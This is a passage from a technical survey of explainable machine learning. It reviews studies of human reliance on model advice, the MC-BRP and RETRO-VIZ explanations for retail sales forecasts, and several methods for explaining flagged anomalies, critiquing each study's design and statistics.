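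People agreed with the model less on unfamiliar defendants than on familiar ones, including when it was wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at catching the model's mistakes on unfamiliar defendants, but agreement would also have fallen without any suspicion. Two judges who make independent errors at the rates in the pretrial row would agree on 54% of familiar cases and 51% of unfamiliar ones, because both are closer to guessing on the unfamiliar cases. In the profession task, people instead agreed with the model more on the unfamiliar short biographies. Together with Chiang and Yin's result, this makes it doubtful that people reliably notice when an input lies outside the training data.

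Users may instead judge a model by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people don't learn how well a model performs, their reliance on it depends on how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. They can come to trust a model this way on easy, ordinary inputs and then keep trusting it on strange ones.

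A warning that led Liu and colleagues' participants to trust their own judgment on flagged cases would, on average, have made their answers worse. An accurate warning would have been easy to write, such as "The model has not learned from anyone under 25," and the model was indeed weak on young defendants. But people were weak on them too, and on short biographies the model was still 8 points better than people. In the courier example, the person who sees a warning also knows which way to correct and roughly how far. Somebody judging a 22-year-old defendant doesn't know this, and the sensible response to a flag may be to look for more information or postpone the decision, neither of which the experiment allowed.

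### A panel for trying out changes

Participants in that study did get explanations, but only of the prediction. Some saw static highlights, with colours showing which features or words counted for or against the predicted answer. Others also had an interactive panel, where they could change a defendant's age or offence type, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. This let them make their own counterfactual explanations, which the researchers hoped would expose faults in the model's reasoning.

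The panel did not improve accuracy. Participants who had it spent about 12 minutes on the study, compared with 7 for the others, and were more likely to find the AI's help useful in the defendant tasks. In judging which features were important, they fixated more on age and race and were less likely to name the features that mattered most in the model's calculation. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Liu and colleagues suspect that the panel reinforced people's existing biases.

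Such a panel also fails to warn users when an input lies outside the training data. If a user changes a defendant's age from 40 to 20, the panel displays the new prediction just as it did the old one, even though the model was trained on data from many 40-year-olds and no 20-year-olds.

Explanations of a prediction can mislead users, who can easily mistake a surprising pattern in the model for an error. In the researchers' pilot interviews with 15 people, participants tended to reject the model's answer when the explanation clashed with their intuition. One objected that the model treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would keep to the terms of release. The researchers think the pattern may be real, because people accused of serious crimes have more to lose by breaking the terms.

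### Teaching users instead

Another approach is to warn people in advance that AI can be wrong or biased, so that they judge each input themselves. In three experiments by Vicente and Matute in a medical setting, such warnings made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. But a general warning applies equally to every input. Someone prone to naive adjusting could respond by trusting the model a little less everywhere, which corrects too much on inliers and still too little on outliers.

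More specific information may work better. In an income-prediction study by Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), users received information from the AI about its strengths and limitations, and their trust then matched its performance more closely. After measuring the problem, Chiang and Yin studied whether lessons about machine learning change how laypeople use a model (*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, 2022).

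He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested practice at finding an AI model's faults. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed there. For each review, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice with ten words highlighted by LIME, and then answered again. They judged ten reviews, then eight, then ten more. The AI's advice was right on eight in each set of ten.

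For three of the four groups, the middle eight reviews were a debugging exercise. Participants marked whether the AI's advice was right and adjusted highlights that seemed misleading. After each review, they learned whether the advice had been correct and which highlights they had missed. The fourth group, the control, judged the same eight reviews as usual, with no feedback. The researchers hoped the exercise would teach people to recognise when the advice was unreliable.

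Among people who did the exercise, accuracy fell from 67% before it to 63% after. They became less willing to take good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 38% of the time before the exercise and 30% after. They also became no better at resisting bad advice. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64% of the time before and 61% after.

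The exercise may have taught people to underestimate the AI. To show its strengths and weaknesses equally, the researchers chose four reviews with correct advice and four with incorrect advice, so people practised on an AI that was right half the time and then worked with one that was right 80% of the time. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early lowered reliance. But participants had underestimated the AI from the start. Across all groups, they guessed on average that it had been right on 5.8 of the first ten reviews, and their guess was almost the same after the second ten. Participants scored 64% overall and would have scored 80% if they had always copied the AI.

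It is less certain that the exercise did harm. The changes from the first ten reviews to the last ten did not differ significantly between the control group and the others, and the study took 51 minutes on average, so tiredness could explain some of the decline. The experiment does show that eight rounds of practice with immediate feedback gave no measurable benefit. The experiment is only indirect evidence about outliers, though, because the reviews came from the same collection as the model's training data. People were learning to spot wrong advice on ordinary inputs, which may be harder than spotting an unusual input.

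Lai and colleagues had 240 participants decide in advance where to trust a model that detects toxic online comments. Participants searched comments by keyword, looked at how the model classified them, and listed keywords for which they thought it worked well. The moderation system would then act on the model's predictions only for comments containing one of those keywords. This approach, which the researchers call conditional delegation, needs no detector for unusual inputs because people decide where to rely on the model, and they do so once instead of at every decision.

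Even these untrained participants wrote rules that made the model more precise, so that a larger share of the comments it reported were toxic. When the model was trained on the same community's comments, combining it with the rules also worked better than reporting every comment that contained a keyword. Explanations of the model's verdicts helped people find good keywords more efficiently. When the model was trained on comments from elsewhere, people's rules again improved its precision, but the combination still did worse than the keywords alone, so the moderators would have been better off without the model.

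## Sales forecasts: showing which values were out of range

Once the real outcome is known, people can see that a prediction was wrong, but they may still want to know why. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2020) studied this for sales analysts at Ahold Delhaize, a large Dutch retailer. The company used simple forecasting models and was considering more complex ones, but it found a complex model's large errors hard to accept when nobody could explain them. Earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues had shown that people who see an algorithm make mistakes tend to go back to a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm outperform the human.

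The researchers' method, Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions (MC-BRP), explains forecasts that turned out badly wrong ("Monte Carlo" refers to repeated random sampling). For each one, it lists a few features of the store and the range each value would have had to fall in for a reasonable prediction. It assumes that large errors come from feature values that were uncommon in the training data, so it explains outliers by starting from the error.

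The model combined many small decision trees to predict a store's sales over four weeks from 45 features, such as staffing, costs and floor area. The researchers trained it on 21,415 records from 2010 to 2013 and tested it on 12,239 records from 2014 and 2015. It explained 96% of the variance in sales.

### What counts as a large error

Lucic and colleagues use Tukey's fences, a common rule for spotting outliers in a list of numbers. Q₁ is the value that a quarter of the numbers lie below, and Q₃ the value that three quarters lie below. An error is large if it exceeds

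Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁).

Suppose a quarter of the errors are below €20,000 and three quarters are below €80,000. The threshold is then 80,000 + 1.5 × 60,000 = €170,000. At the retailer, 4% of predictions had large errors by this rule.

The threshold is relative to the model's own errors, so if a better model halved every error, the threshold would halve too, and the same 4% would still count as large. The rule also measures errors in money rather than as a percentage, so big stores will probably cross the threshold more often. A 10% error is €300,000 for a store that sells €3 million, but only €50,000 for one that sells €500,000.

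### From an error to a range

For each large error, MC-BRP works as follows:

1. LIME ranks the features by their influence on this prediction, and the method keeps the top five.
2. For each of the five, the method calculates an upper and a lower Tukey fence from the records that the model predicted reasonably well.
3. It draws 10,000 random values between the fences and puts each one into a copy of the record in place of the real value.
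4. The model predicts sales for every copy. The method keeps a copy if the new prediction is close enough to the store's actual sales not to count as a large error.
5. For each feature, the method reports the mean of the values in the kept copies, plus or minus one standard deviation, as the reasonable range. It also reports the trend, which is whether predicted sales rise or fall as the feature increases.

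The result is a counterfactual explanation with ranges instead of single values. A value can be "out of range" and still give a reasonable prediction, because many of the kept values lie more than one standard deviation from the mean. The share is about a third if the kept values follow a bell curve and 42% if they are spread evenly.

The paper gives this example of an explanation:

| Feature | Value | Reasonable range |
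|---|---|---|
| Total contract hours | 9,628 | 4,140–6,565 |
| Advertising costs | 18,160.67 | 8,290–15,322 |
| Number of transactions | 97,332 | 51,219–75,600 |
| Total headcount | 226 | 95–153 |
| Floor surface | 2,013.6 | 972–1,725 |

The trend is upward for all five features, so lower values would reduce the prediction. Since every value is too high, the model must have predicted too much. Four of the five features roughly measure how big and busy a store is, and advertising costs probably grow with size too. The five rows may therefore all reflect one reason, that this store is much larger than those the model predicts well. Giving a separate range for each feature also can't show an odd combination, such as a large floor with very few staff.

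A more serious problem is that step 4 compares the prediction for an altered store with the sales of the real one. Suppose a burst pipe closes an ordinary store for half the month, so that it sells €500,000 instead of the predicted €1 million. MC-BRP searches for values that bring the prediction down towards €500,000. It may find that a smaller floor area would do this and report the store's normal floor area as too large, even though the low sales were due to the burst pipe, which isn't in the data.

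### How well the ranges separate errors

To check their assumption about unusual values, the researchers ran MC-BRP on the whole test set. All five features were out of range for 48% of the large errors, but also for 24% of the reasonable predictions. If the features varied independently, each would have to be out of range in about three quarters of the reasonable predictions to produce that 24%, so they probably rise and fall together.

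Having all five features out of range is only a weak sign of a large error, because reasonable predictions are far more common than large errors. Out of 10,000 predictions, 400 are large errors and 9,600 are reasonable. All five features are out of range in 192 of the large errors and 2,304 of the reasonable predictions, so only about 8% of the predictions with this pattern are large errors. Seeing the pattern should therefore raise an analyst's estimate of the chance of a large error from 4% to about 8%, and seeing at least one feature in range should lower it to about 3%.

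Lucic and colleagues fairly describe their explanations as "at least somewhat able to distinguish" the two kinds of prediction. But because the ranges depend on the actual sales through step 4, the comparison doesn't show how well unusual values would predict an error in advance.

LIME alone separated large errors from reasonable predictions even less. Advertising costs took 18.8% of the top-five places for large errors and 18.7% for reasonable predictions, and the other features also had similar shares in both groups. (The paper describes these figures as shares of predictions, but each column adds up to about 95%, so they must be shares of places.) This is to be expected because LIME shows which features influence a prediction, and floor area influences the forecast for an ordinary store as much as for a huge one. The researchers tried LIME explanations on a few employees, who could not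 make sense of questions about errors.

### The study of 75 people

In the user study, 44 people saw MC-BRP explanations and 31 in a control group did not. Slightly more than half of each group worked at Ahold Delhaize, in roles such as data scientist, human-resources strategist or senior executive. The rest came from the University of Amsterdam. Everyone took a short tutorial on predictive models, saw a plot of predicted against actual sales, and learned that 4% of predictions had large errors. They then rated four statements about the model, once at this point and again at the end.

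In between, the people with explanations did three tasks. In two of them, they saw a store's values with the explanation and had to say whether the prediction would have a large error. In each of these, 37 of 44 (84.1%) answered correctly. In the third, they also knew the outcome and had to say how the values should change to give a reasonable prediction, and 33 of 44 (75.0%) answered correctly. These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's conclusion gives 84.5% and 76.2%, which would fit 42 participants, and Lučić's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), repeats the mismatch.

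The answers show that most people could read the explanation, but not that they could recognise a bad forecast, because the ranges had been calculated with the actual sales and people could answer the first two questions by checking whether the values were in range. On the full test set, someone who expected a large error whenever all five values were out of range would be wrong 92% of the time. Everyone also saw the same three examples, so the scores may depend on which examples the researchers picked.

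At the end, people who were given explanations agreed more with "I understand why the model makes large errors in predictions" than the control group did (χ² = 18.2, p < 0.0001). The difference was significant among both university researchers and the retailer's staff, though weaker among the staff. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other three statements, which were about supporting the model's use, trusting it and finding its outputs mostly reasonable.

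The control group had no comparable task. In a trial run, people without explanations had found the questions confusing, so the researchers showed the control group the values and the outcome and asked whether this was enough information to tell why the error was or wasn't large. We therefore don't know how many of them would have answered the original questions correctly. The replacement question, asked shortly before people rated their understanding, may also have reminded them that they didn't understand the errors, which would exaggerate the benefit of the explanations.

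The researchers also recruited the control group in a later round than the group that saw explanations, instead of assigning people to the groups at random. The groups' first ratings did not differ significantly, but the groups could have differed in other ways.

### Is unchanged trust a failure?

The study was too small to rule out a change in trust. If about half of each group agrees with a statement, the groups have to differ by roughly 23 percentage points for the difference to be significant. "No significant change" is therefore a safer conclusion than the paper's claim that the explanations have no impact on trust.

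But trust may really have stayed the same. An explanation of the model's failures is not an obvious reason to trust it more, or a reason to trust it less everywhere, since 96% of its predictions were reasonable by the researchers' definition. An analyst who learns that the model overestimates very large stores should rely on it less for those stores and perhaps more for the others. Her overall trust rating might not change, and it would then look the same as that of a colleague who ignored the explanation.

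Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the general case against using trust ratings for this purpose, because a person can trust a system without checking its advice, or distrust it and still have to use it. They reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions, and 20 used novices. A test with forecasters at a retailer would therefore be valuable, but no participants in the study by Lucic and colleagues used a forecast to make a decision.

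It is also unclear whether people should have supported deployment, because they saw how the new model's predictions compared with actual sales, but not how the company's existing forecasts did. Among those who saw explanations, the university researchers were more willing to trust the model and support its use, while most of the retailer's staff were neutral about trusting it. Neutrality seems reasonable given what they had seen.

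### Explaining a forecast before the sales are known

Because step 4 needs the actual sales, MC-BRP can help analysts review last month's failures but can't warn them about next month's. de Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021), in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, developed a method for the same retailer that works before the outcome is known. The method, RETRO-VIZ, first discards the tenth of the training records on which the model had its largest errors. It then finds the remaining records most similar to the new one and calculates two distances. The first, d₁, is the average distance from the new record to these neighbours, and the second, d₂, is the difference between the predicted sales and the neighbours' average actual sales. The score is

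R = −(β × d₁ + (1 − β) × d₂),

where β is normally 0.5. The method usually rescales the score to run from 0 to 1, with low scores for predictions that deserve less trust. A chart shows the new store as one line and its neighbours as others, across all the features and the sales.

In one example, a store scores 0.091. It is much larger than its neighbours and spends more on advertising, but its predicted sales are about the same as theirs. De Bie and colleagues infer that its real sales will probably be higher than predicted. In the MC-BRP example, though, the prediction for an unusually large store was too high, so an analyst can't tell from a store's unusual size alone whether to adjust a prediction up or down. She can at least compare the prediction with the neighbours' actual sales.

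The researchers tested the score on 117 combinations of datasets and models. Lower scores went with larger errors in all of them, with an average correlation of −0.56. On the retailer's own sales data, the correlation was only −0.06 for a linear regression but −0.78 or stronger for some other models. The score worked less well for models made of decision trees, whose predictions stay close to values from the training data, so d₂ is rarely large. The sales model in the MC-BRP study was also made of decision trees.

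Using only the charts, 41 of the company's analysts and data scientists chose the more trustworthy prediction in each of three pairs. Between 93% and 98% chose correctly in each pair, but "correct" meant agreeing with the score, whatever the real error, and there was no control group. Although 63% agreed that the chart showed them how accurate the prediction was, it shows only how well the prediction fits similar past cases, which the researchers distinguish from being correct.

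Lucic and colleagues had suggested letting a model abstain when the values are unusual. Pugnana, Mougan and Nielsen (2023), in *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation*, built a model that abstains when its prediction is too uncertain. In tests on 69 datasets, letting the model decline half of the cases reduced its average squared error on the rest by about 45%. To explain the refusals, the researchers trained a second model to imitate them and calculated Shapley values for that model. These explanations are only as faithful as the imitation is accurate, and the researchers did not test them on users.

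One can also explain a forecast's uncertainty. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) starts from a prediction interval, a range that should contain the real value with a chosen probability, and divides its width among the features. An analyst could then see which features make next month's forecast uncertain. The exact calculation trains a separate model for every subset of the features. That is 32 models for five features but about 35 trillion for the retailer's 45, so the paper also gives an approximation.

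*Getting a CLUE* (2020) uses counterfactual examples, which show how an input would have to change for the model to become certain. In its user study, participants' average accuracy was 82% with these examples and 62% with randomly chosen ones.

A small medical study comes closer to measuring whether trust moves in the right direction for each prediction. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) divides a prediction's uncertainty among its features, giving more weight to features that matter for the prediction. Such an explanation shows users what information to get next. For example, when the method traced much of the uncertainty in a wrong lung-cancer prediction to the feature "Smoker", an oncologist remarked that one would need to know how much the man smoked.

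They then showed five medical experts nine pictures of blood cells, each with the model's prediction and an uncertainty score. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. After seeing which parts of the picture caused the uncertainty, they tended to become more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones with a high uncertainty score. For wrong predictions with a low score, the effect was mixed. In four responses, experts became more confident in a wrong prediction, each time because the explanation matched their doubts about the picture.

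## Anomaly analysts: which features to show, and in what order

The retailer's analysts saw five features for each store. An analyst looking for intruders in a company's network may face hundreds or thousands for each flagged user, and must decide whether that user is a threat. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, point out that a threat can be missed either because the detector fails to flag it or because the analyst looks at a correct flag and doesn't see what is wrong. If the detector flags 90% of intruders and the analyst recognises 80% of those, the detector and analyst together catch only 72%.

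The researchers distinguish outliers from anomalies, which are outliers of the kind the analyst is looking for. An employee who copies and prints an unusually large number of documents is an outlier, but may have an innocent reason.

A sequential feature explanation is meant to save the analyst effort by listing features in order of importance. She sees the value of the first feature, then the second as well, and so on, and stops as soon as she can decide. The list is scored by its minimum feature prefix, which is the number of features she has to see before she recognises an anomaly, so the best possible score is 1.

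### Four ways to order the features

The methods need a detector that estimates a probability density, which is high where data points are crowded and low where they are sparse. The detector must also be able to calculate the density for any subset of the features, ignoring the rest. Marginal methods measure how abnormal a point looks when only some features are visible. Dropout methods measure how much more normal it looks when some features are hidden. Each comes in an independent form, which scores every feature once, and a sequential form, which takes earlier choices into account:

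- Independent marginal sorts the features by their individual densities, lowest first.
- Sequential marginal starts with the same feature, then keeps adding whichever feature makes the joint density of all the chosen features lowest.
- Independent dropout gives each feature the score f(all features except this one) − f(all features), where f is the density, and puts the highest score first.
- Sequential dropout takes away the feature whose removal leaves the highest density, then does the same with the features that remain.

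Take again the tall person with small feet, whose height is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose shoe size is 1.5 below, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two. Suppose this person also has a resting pulse 2 standard deviations above average, and that pulse has nothing to do with height or shoe size. If all three follow a normal distribution, the densities are:

| Visible features | Density |
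|---|---|
| Height | 0.130 |
| Shoe size | 0.130 |
| Pulse | 0.054 |
| Height and pulse | 0.0070 |
| Shoe size and pulse | 0.0070 |
| Height and shoe size | 0.0000035 |

Both marginal methods start with the pulse, which has the lowest density of the three features on its own. The sequential method then adds either height or shoe size, which tie at 0.0070. It never evaluates height and shoe size without the pulse, although their joint density is about 2,000 times lower.

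Independent dropout hides one feature at a time and compares the densities of the remaining features. Hiding either height or shoe size leaves a density of 0.0070, while hiding the pulse leaves 0.0000035, so height and shoe size come first. Sequential dropout also starts with one of these two, say height, but keeps it hidden when choosing the next feature. Without the height, the small feet are less unusual. Hiding the pulse next leaves a density of 0.130, while hiding the shoe size leaves 0.054, so the pulse comes second.

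| Method | Order | Features shown before height and shoe size are both visible |
|---|---|---|
| Independent marginal | pulse, height, shoe size | 3 |
| Sequential marginal | pulse, height, shoe size | 3 |
| Independent dropout | height, shoe size, pulse | 2 |
| Sequential dropout | height, pulse, shoe size | 3 |

The difference matters to an analyst who stops after two features. An analyst who sees only pulse and height has no reason for alarm, because about 4% of ordinary people have a pulse and height at least as unusual as this person's. Only about one person in 77,000 has a combination of height and shoe size this unusual.

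Other methods avoid this problem by searching for the smallest set of features on which the outlier score passes a threshold. Panjei and colleagues give this as one of two definitions of "outlying attributes". Such a search would find height and shoe size directly. It is easy with three features, but 41 features form 820 pairs and 10,660 triples, and the number of combinations keeps growing as the sets get larger.

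### Experiments with simulated analysts

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the four methods with a simulated analyst instead of human ones. From seven public datasets with 3 to 11 features, they made more than 10,000 test sets, each containing some kinds of record that counted as normal and a small number of other records that counted as anomalies. The detector averaged up to 45 density models. To simulate the analyst, the researchers used the true labels to train a separate classifier for every subset of features. Each classifier estimated the probability that a record was normal given only the values shown. The simulated analyst recognised an anomaly when this probability fell to a set threshold, and the researchers averaged the results over thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

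All four methods needed fewer features than a random order. The marginal methods were significantly better than dropout on four of the seven datasets and never significantly worse. On one of those four, Shuttle, dropout did little better than a random order. The researchers also tested the methods on a larger dataset of about 620,000 network connections, including about 4,000 attacks, with 41 features. On this dataset, the simulated analyst needed barely more than one feature on average with the marginal methods, and many more with dropout.

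Independent dropout performed best in the worked example but did poorly here, probably because few of these anomalies resemble the tall person with small feet. An ideal method, which chose features by consulting the simulated analyst, needed close to one feature on most datasets. When one value is enough to reveal an anomaly, a method that considers values one at a time will do well, and the sequential methods scored almost the same as the independent ones. Siddiqui and colleagues also suspect that dropout gives too weak a signal for the first few choices. A point that is abnormal in several ways stays abnormal when one feature is hidden, so all the densities that dropout compares are close to zero, and small errors in the detector's estimates may decide the order.

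Combinations of features mattered more when the researchers replaced the detector's density with the simulated analyst's own probabilities, in effect giving the methods a perfect detector. Sequential marginal then often beat independent marginal, and it nearly matched the ideal method on all but one dataset. The researchers recommend sequential marginal based on both sets of results.

We can't tell from these experiments how much effort a person would save. The simulated analyst had learned from labelled anomalies what to look for, while a human analyst may be seeing a new kind of attack for the first time. The experiments also scored the lists only on true anomalies. Siddiqui and colleagues say that their lists may not help an analyst clear a normal point faster, but they did not measure how often the simulated analyst would have mistaken a normal point for an anomaly. Such mistakes could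 well happen, because the list begins with the most suspicious features and the analyst stops once she is suspicious enough. If an employee prints a lot for an innocent reason, the features that make him look suspicious would come first and those that could clear him would come last. Where most flags are false alarms, the harm from these mistakes could outweigh the effort saved.

### Scatter plots for a list of outliers

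A scatter plot can show at a glance how feature values are related, whereas an analyst given a list of features has to work this out. *LOOKOUT on Time-Evolving Graphs* (Gupta, Eswaran and colleagues, 2017) presents LookOut, which takes a list of outliers and chooses a few two-feature plots in which the outliers stand out from the other points.

LookOut first runs a detector on every pair of features, which gives each outlier a score in each possible plot. The user sets a budget, such as two plots. LookOut then searches for the set of plots that maximises the sum, over all outliers, of each outlier's highest score in any chosen plot. A second plot that shows the same outliers as the first adds little to this sum, so the method tends to pick plots that cover different outliers. It picks plots greedily, one at a time, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible sum.

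The tall person with small feet can be shown in three possible plots. Using squared Mahalanobis distance, height against shoe size scores 22.5 and the other two plots score 6.25 each. LookOut would therefore correctly show height against shoe size first, with the person far from a diagonal cloud of other people. It could still miss an outlier that is odd only in a combination of three features.

The researchers tried LookOut on emails between 151 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Pairing twelve measures of email behaviour gives 66 possible plots. Given two top executives, Kenneth Lay and Jeff Skilling, as the outliers and a budget of two plots, LookOut chose one plot for each. Skilling had an unusually long gap between emails for someone who wrote to so many colleagues, and Lay wrote to unusually many people for the length of time he was sending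 email. A list of single features could hide these odd combinations.

Gupta and colleagues did not test the plots on analysts. They measured quality by the average score that LookOut maximises, so the experiments mainly confirm that the selection works. The plots also show the ordinary points, so an analyst may notice that a flagged point isn't far from them. But LookOut picks the plots where flagged points look most anomalous, and with enough features, even an ordinary point will probably look odd in at least one plot.

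### Rules for groups of outliers

When many outliers have the same cause, explaining them one by one wastes time. *Explaining Anomalies in Groups with Characterizing Subspace Rules* (Macha and Akoglu, 2017) introduces x-PACS, which describes groups of anomalies by the ranges their values fall in. The method needs data with the anomalies already labelled. It searches for ranges of one or more features that contain many anomalies and few normal points, and adjusts their boundaries. From these candidates it selects the set of rules that identifies the anomalies in the fewest bits, which favours a few short rules that overlap little and contain few normal points.

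The method produces no group rule for a single tall person with small feet. If the data contained twenty such people, it might produce the rule "height 1 to 2 standard deviations above average and shoe size 1 to 2 below". The rule needs both conditions because many ordinary people meet one of them but hardly anyone meets both. It would include pulse only if most of the twenty also had an unusual pulse.

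In a test of x-PACS on photographs of faces, the anomalies were eight people with sunglasses or white T-shirts and one man with a beard. x-PACS found two rules for the eight and left the bearded man as a separate outlier. When the researchers added three more bearded faces, it produced a third rule for beards. On data from 683 breast tumours, five rules covered 226 of the 239 malignant tumours and 17 of the 444 benign ones. One rule was a "chromatin" value between 0.63 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The upper limit probably reflects the method's preference for narrow ranges, but a reader could take it to mean that higher values are harmless.

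x-PACS produced about as many rules per dataset (2.6) as Ripper (2.4), an older program that learns rules from labelled data. The x-PACS rules had narrower ranges and detected new anomalies better. Macha and Akoglu did not test whether analysts understood the rules.

### Rules that say what should have been the case

*PARs* (Feng, 2023), short for predicate-based association rules, explains an outlier by a rule that ordinary data follow and the outlier breaks. In the paper's example, a detector flags a water tank whose level is 11.1, with the pump on and the valve closed. The explanation is the rule "If the level is above 10 and the pump is on, the valve should be open." From this rule, the operator can see which feature looks wrong and what value to expect instead.

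The method collects such rules from the training data beforehand. Each rule has up to four conditions and one expected result. In Feng's experiments, the conditions and the result had to occur together in more than 1% of the records (the threshold was higher for very small datasets), and the result had to hold in more than 90% of the records that met the conditions. When the detector flags a point, the method finds the rules it breaks and shows those that held most reliably and covered the most data. Each numerical feature also has a separate rule for extreme values, which a value breaks only if it is more than 3 standard deviations from the average.

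For the tall person with small feet, a possible rule is "If height is more than 1 standard deviation above average, shoe size should be above average." This is true of about 97% of people that tall. The pulse, at 2 standard deviations, does not break the rule for pulse, so the explanation leaves it out. One could equally start from shoe size, and the reverse rule would then flag height. The water tank is ambiguous in the same way, since the valve may be stuck, or someone may have closed it correctly and forgotten to turn off the pump.

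PARs also learns its rules without using the detector, so the rule an input breaks may not be the reason the detector flagged it. Feng accepts this because operators need to find out what is wrong with the equipment, not how the detector works. Such an explanation can be useful without being faithful to the detector, but it won't reveal that the detector uses the wrong features.

Ordinary records can break these rules too, since a rule may have exceptions in up to a tenth of the cases it applies to. But Feng found that false alarms were less likely than correct flags to break any rule. He suggests that finding no rule for a flag could limit the harm from a false alarm.

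### What 30 users preferred

Feng showed a table of explanations for the water tank to 30 people who regularly use anomaly detection at work, for example to maintain equipment or find network intruders. They ranked the forms of explanation by usefulness, and 24 of the 30 put PARs first, giving it an average rank of 1.4. Anchors came second at 2.3. It also gives a rule, but the rule only states which values lead to a flag ("level above 10, pump on, valve closed"). LIME averaged 3.8 and SHAP 4.1, and a bare list of abnormal features came last at 5.3. Participants said the rules were easier to understand and more specific about the suspect feature.

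The participants were experienced users, so their opinions on what they would like to see are useful. But they made no decisions about alerts, so the study can't show that the rules lead to better ones. Feng also asked them to assume that every explanation was accurate, which removes the main difficulty of using one. In practice, the rule may identify the wrong feature, and "the valve should be open" could then be more likely than a vague chart to send an operator to the wrong place. Participants saw only one example, in which the rule matches a physical law that any operator would recognise. Most rules from real data will be less obvious, and some will be coincidences. The table also contained no false alarm, so the study couldn't test whether a persuasive explanation does harm when the alert is wrong. Testing whether PARs helps would take an experiment in which people decide on alerts with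 and without it, like those in the next section.

### Scoring explanations when nobody knows the cause

Real datasets seldom include a record of which features made a point anomalous, so researchers often test faithfulness instead. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) uses a test with two parts, deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces the named features with their typical values, most important first, and measures how fast the anomaly score drops. Insertion starts from typical values, restores the real ones in the same order, and measures how fast the score recovers. These resemble the dropout and marginal methods, but they fill in typical values instead of ignoring the hidden features.

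The filled-in values can distort both the insertion and deletion tests. In the example, the pulse alone is more unusual than the height alone, with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4 against 2.25. But restoring the height first in the insertion test gives 6.25, because the height is then combined with an average shoe size, which is small for someone that tall. Insertion therefore favours an explanation that starts with height, although both marginal methods start with the pulse. In the deletion test, replacing the height with the average lowers the full score from 26.5 to 10.25, and part of the remaining score comes from small feet on a person of average height, a combination the replacement created.

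Diop compared several explanation methods on 33 real datasets, scoring each by its insertion score minus its deletion score. Random explanations scored about 0. Diop's own detector, WAND, looks for directions in the data along which a point is extreme. Attributions read directly from these directions scored 0.63, compared with 0.52 for SHAP and 0.34 for LIME on the same detector. SHAP also had to run the detector nearly 10,000 times for each explanation, while WAND's own attributions needed no extra runs.

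One can instead check whether rules detect other anomalies. Feng turned the five best rules for one outlier into a small detector and ran it on the rest of the test data. Of its flags, 67% were correct, compared with 55% for Anchors, and it found 39% of the anomalies, compared with 21% for Anchors. A good score suggests that the rule describes more than one odd record, though a correct explanation of a unique fault would fail this test.

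A third approach takes the cause from human records. *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (Jadhav, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations for suspicious company accounts with the items auditors had criticised in their reports. Language models picked out the sentences containing criticism, and a program matched them to the 42 financial variables in the data. The match could be loose. For example, the program matched a remark about disputed sales tax to total current liabilities.

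The comparison covered only seven of the 20 most suspicious companies for 2014. The researchers reasonably left out companies for which the models had not agreed on any criticism. But they also left out the methods' worst failures, the companies for which none of the five explanation methods had selected any variable that the auditors criticised. Even for the remaining seven, only about a fifth of the variables selected by one of the best methods were correct.

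### Tests with planted causes

Researchers can know which features make a record anomalous if they create the anomaly themselves. Feng changed one to three features at random in ordinary records from 17 datasets and kept the records that a detector then flagged. When each method could name as many features as had been changed, PARs found 66% of the changed features on average, a neural-network method called ATON 62%, SHAP 59% and LIME 39%. The top three scores are close. Random changes may also resemble typing errors more than fraud or a failing machine.

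Feng knew of no public table of real data with labels showing which features made each anomaly unusual. *Tab-Shapley* (2025) later used 12 real datasets with such labels, which another team had published in 2021. These datasets avoid the artificial changes, but the accuracy of their labels depends on the procedure that produced them.

Diop's tests on artificial data separate extreme single values from odd combinations. The data had 50 to 200 correlated features, and each anomaly deviated in three or six of them. The score is an AUROC, here the probability that an explanation ranks a responsible feature above one that isn't responsible, so guessing gives 0.5:

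| Explanation | Extreme single values | Odd combinations |
|---|---|---|
| WAND, from gradients | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| WAND, from directions | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| ECOD | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.50 |

ECOD, a detector that examines each feature separately, barely detected the odd combinations (AUROC 0.53). WAND detected them well (0.91), but its explanations were still poor at identifying the features responsible. So even when an odd combination among 100 features is correctly flagged, the list of features shown to the analyst may begin with the wrong ones.

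Results on a real system are even worse. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, deliberately caused faults in a working data-storage system by disconnecting disks, disrupting a server's network connection and stopping programs. They recorded 171 measurements every minute for 18 hours in each of 215 runs, some of which had no faults. Three of the best detectors ranked the measurements by how much each had contributed to the outlier score. The rankings were almost no better than random at identifying the measurements that belonged to the faulty parts. They did worst on disk failures, which affected 4 to 12 measurements on average, and best on a type of fault that affected about 140 of the 171, where even a random list would be mostly right.

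The labels mark only the parts that the researchers tampered with, but a fault can also disturb measurements elsewhere in the system. A detector that ranks those measurements first may correctly show what triggered it and still direct the engineer to a symptom instead of the cause.

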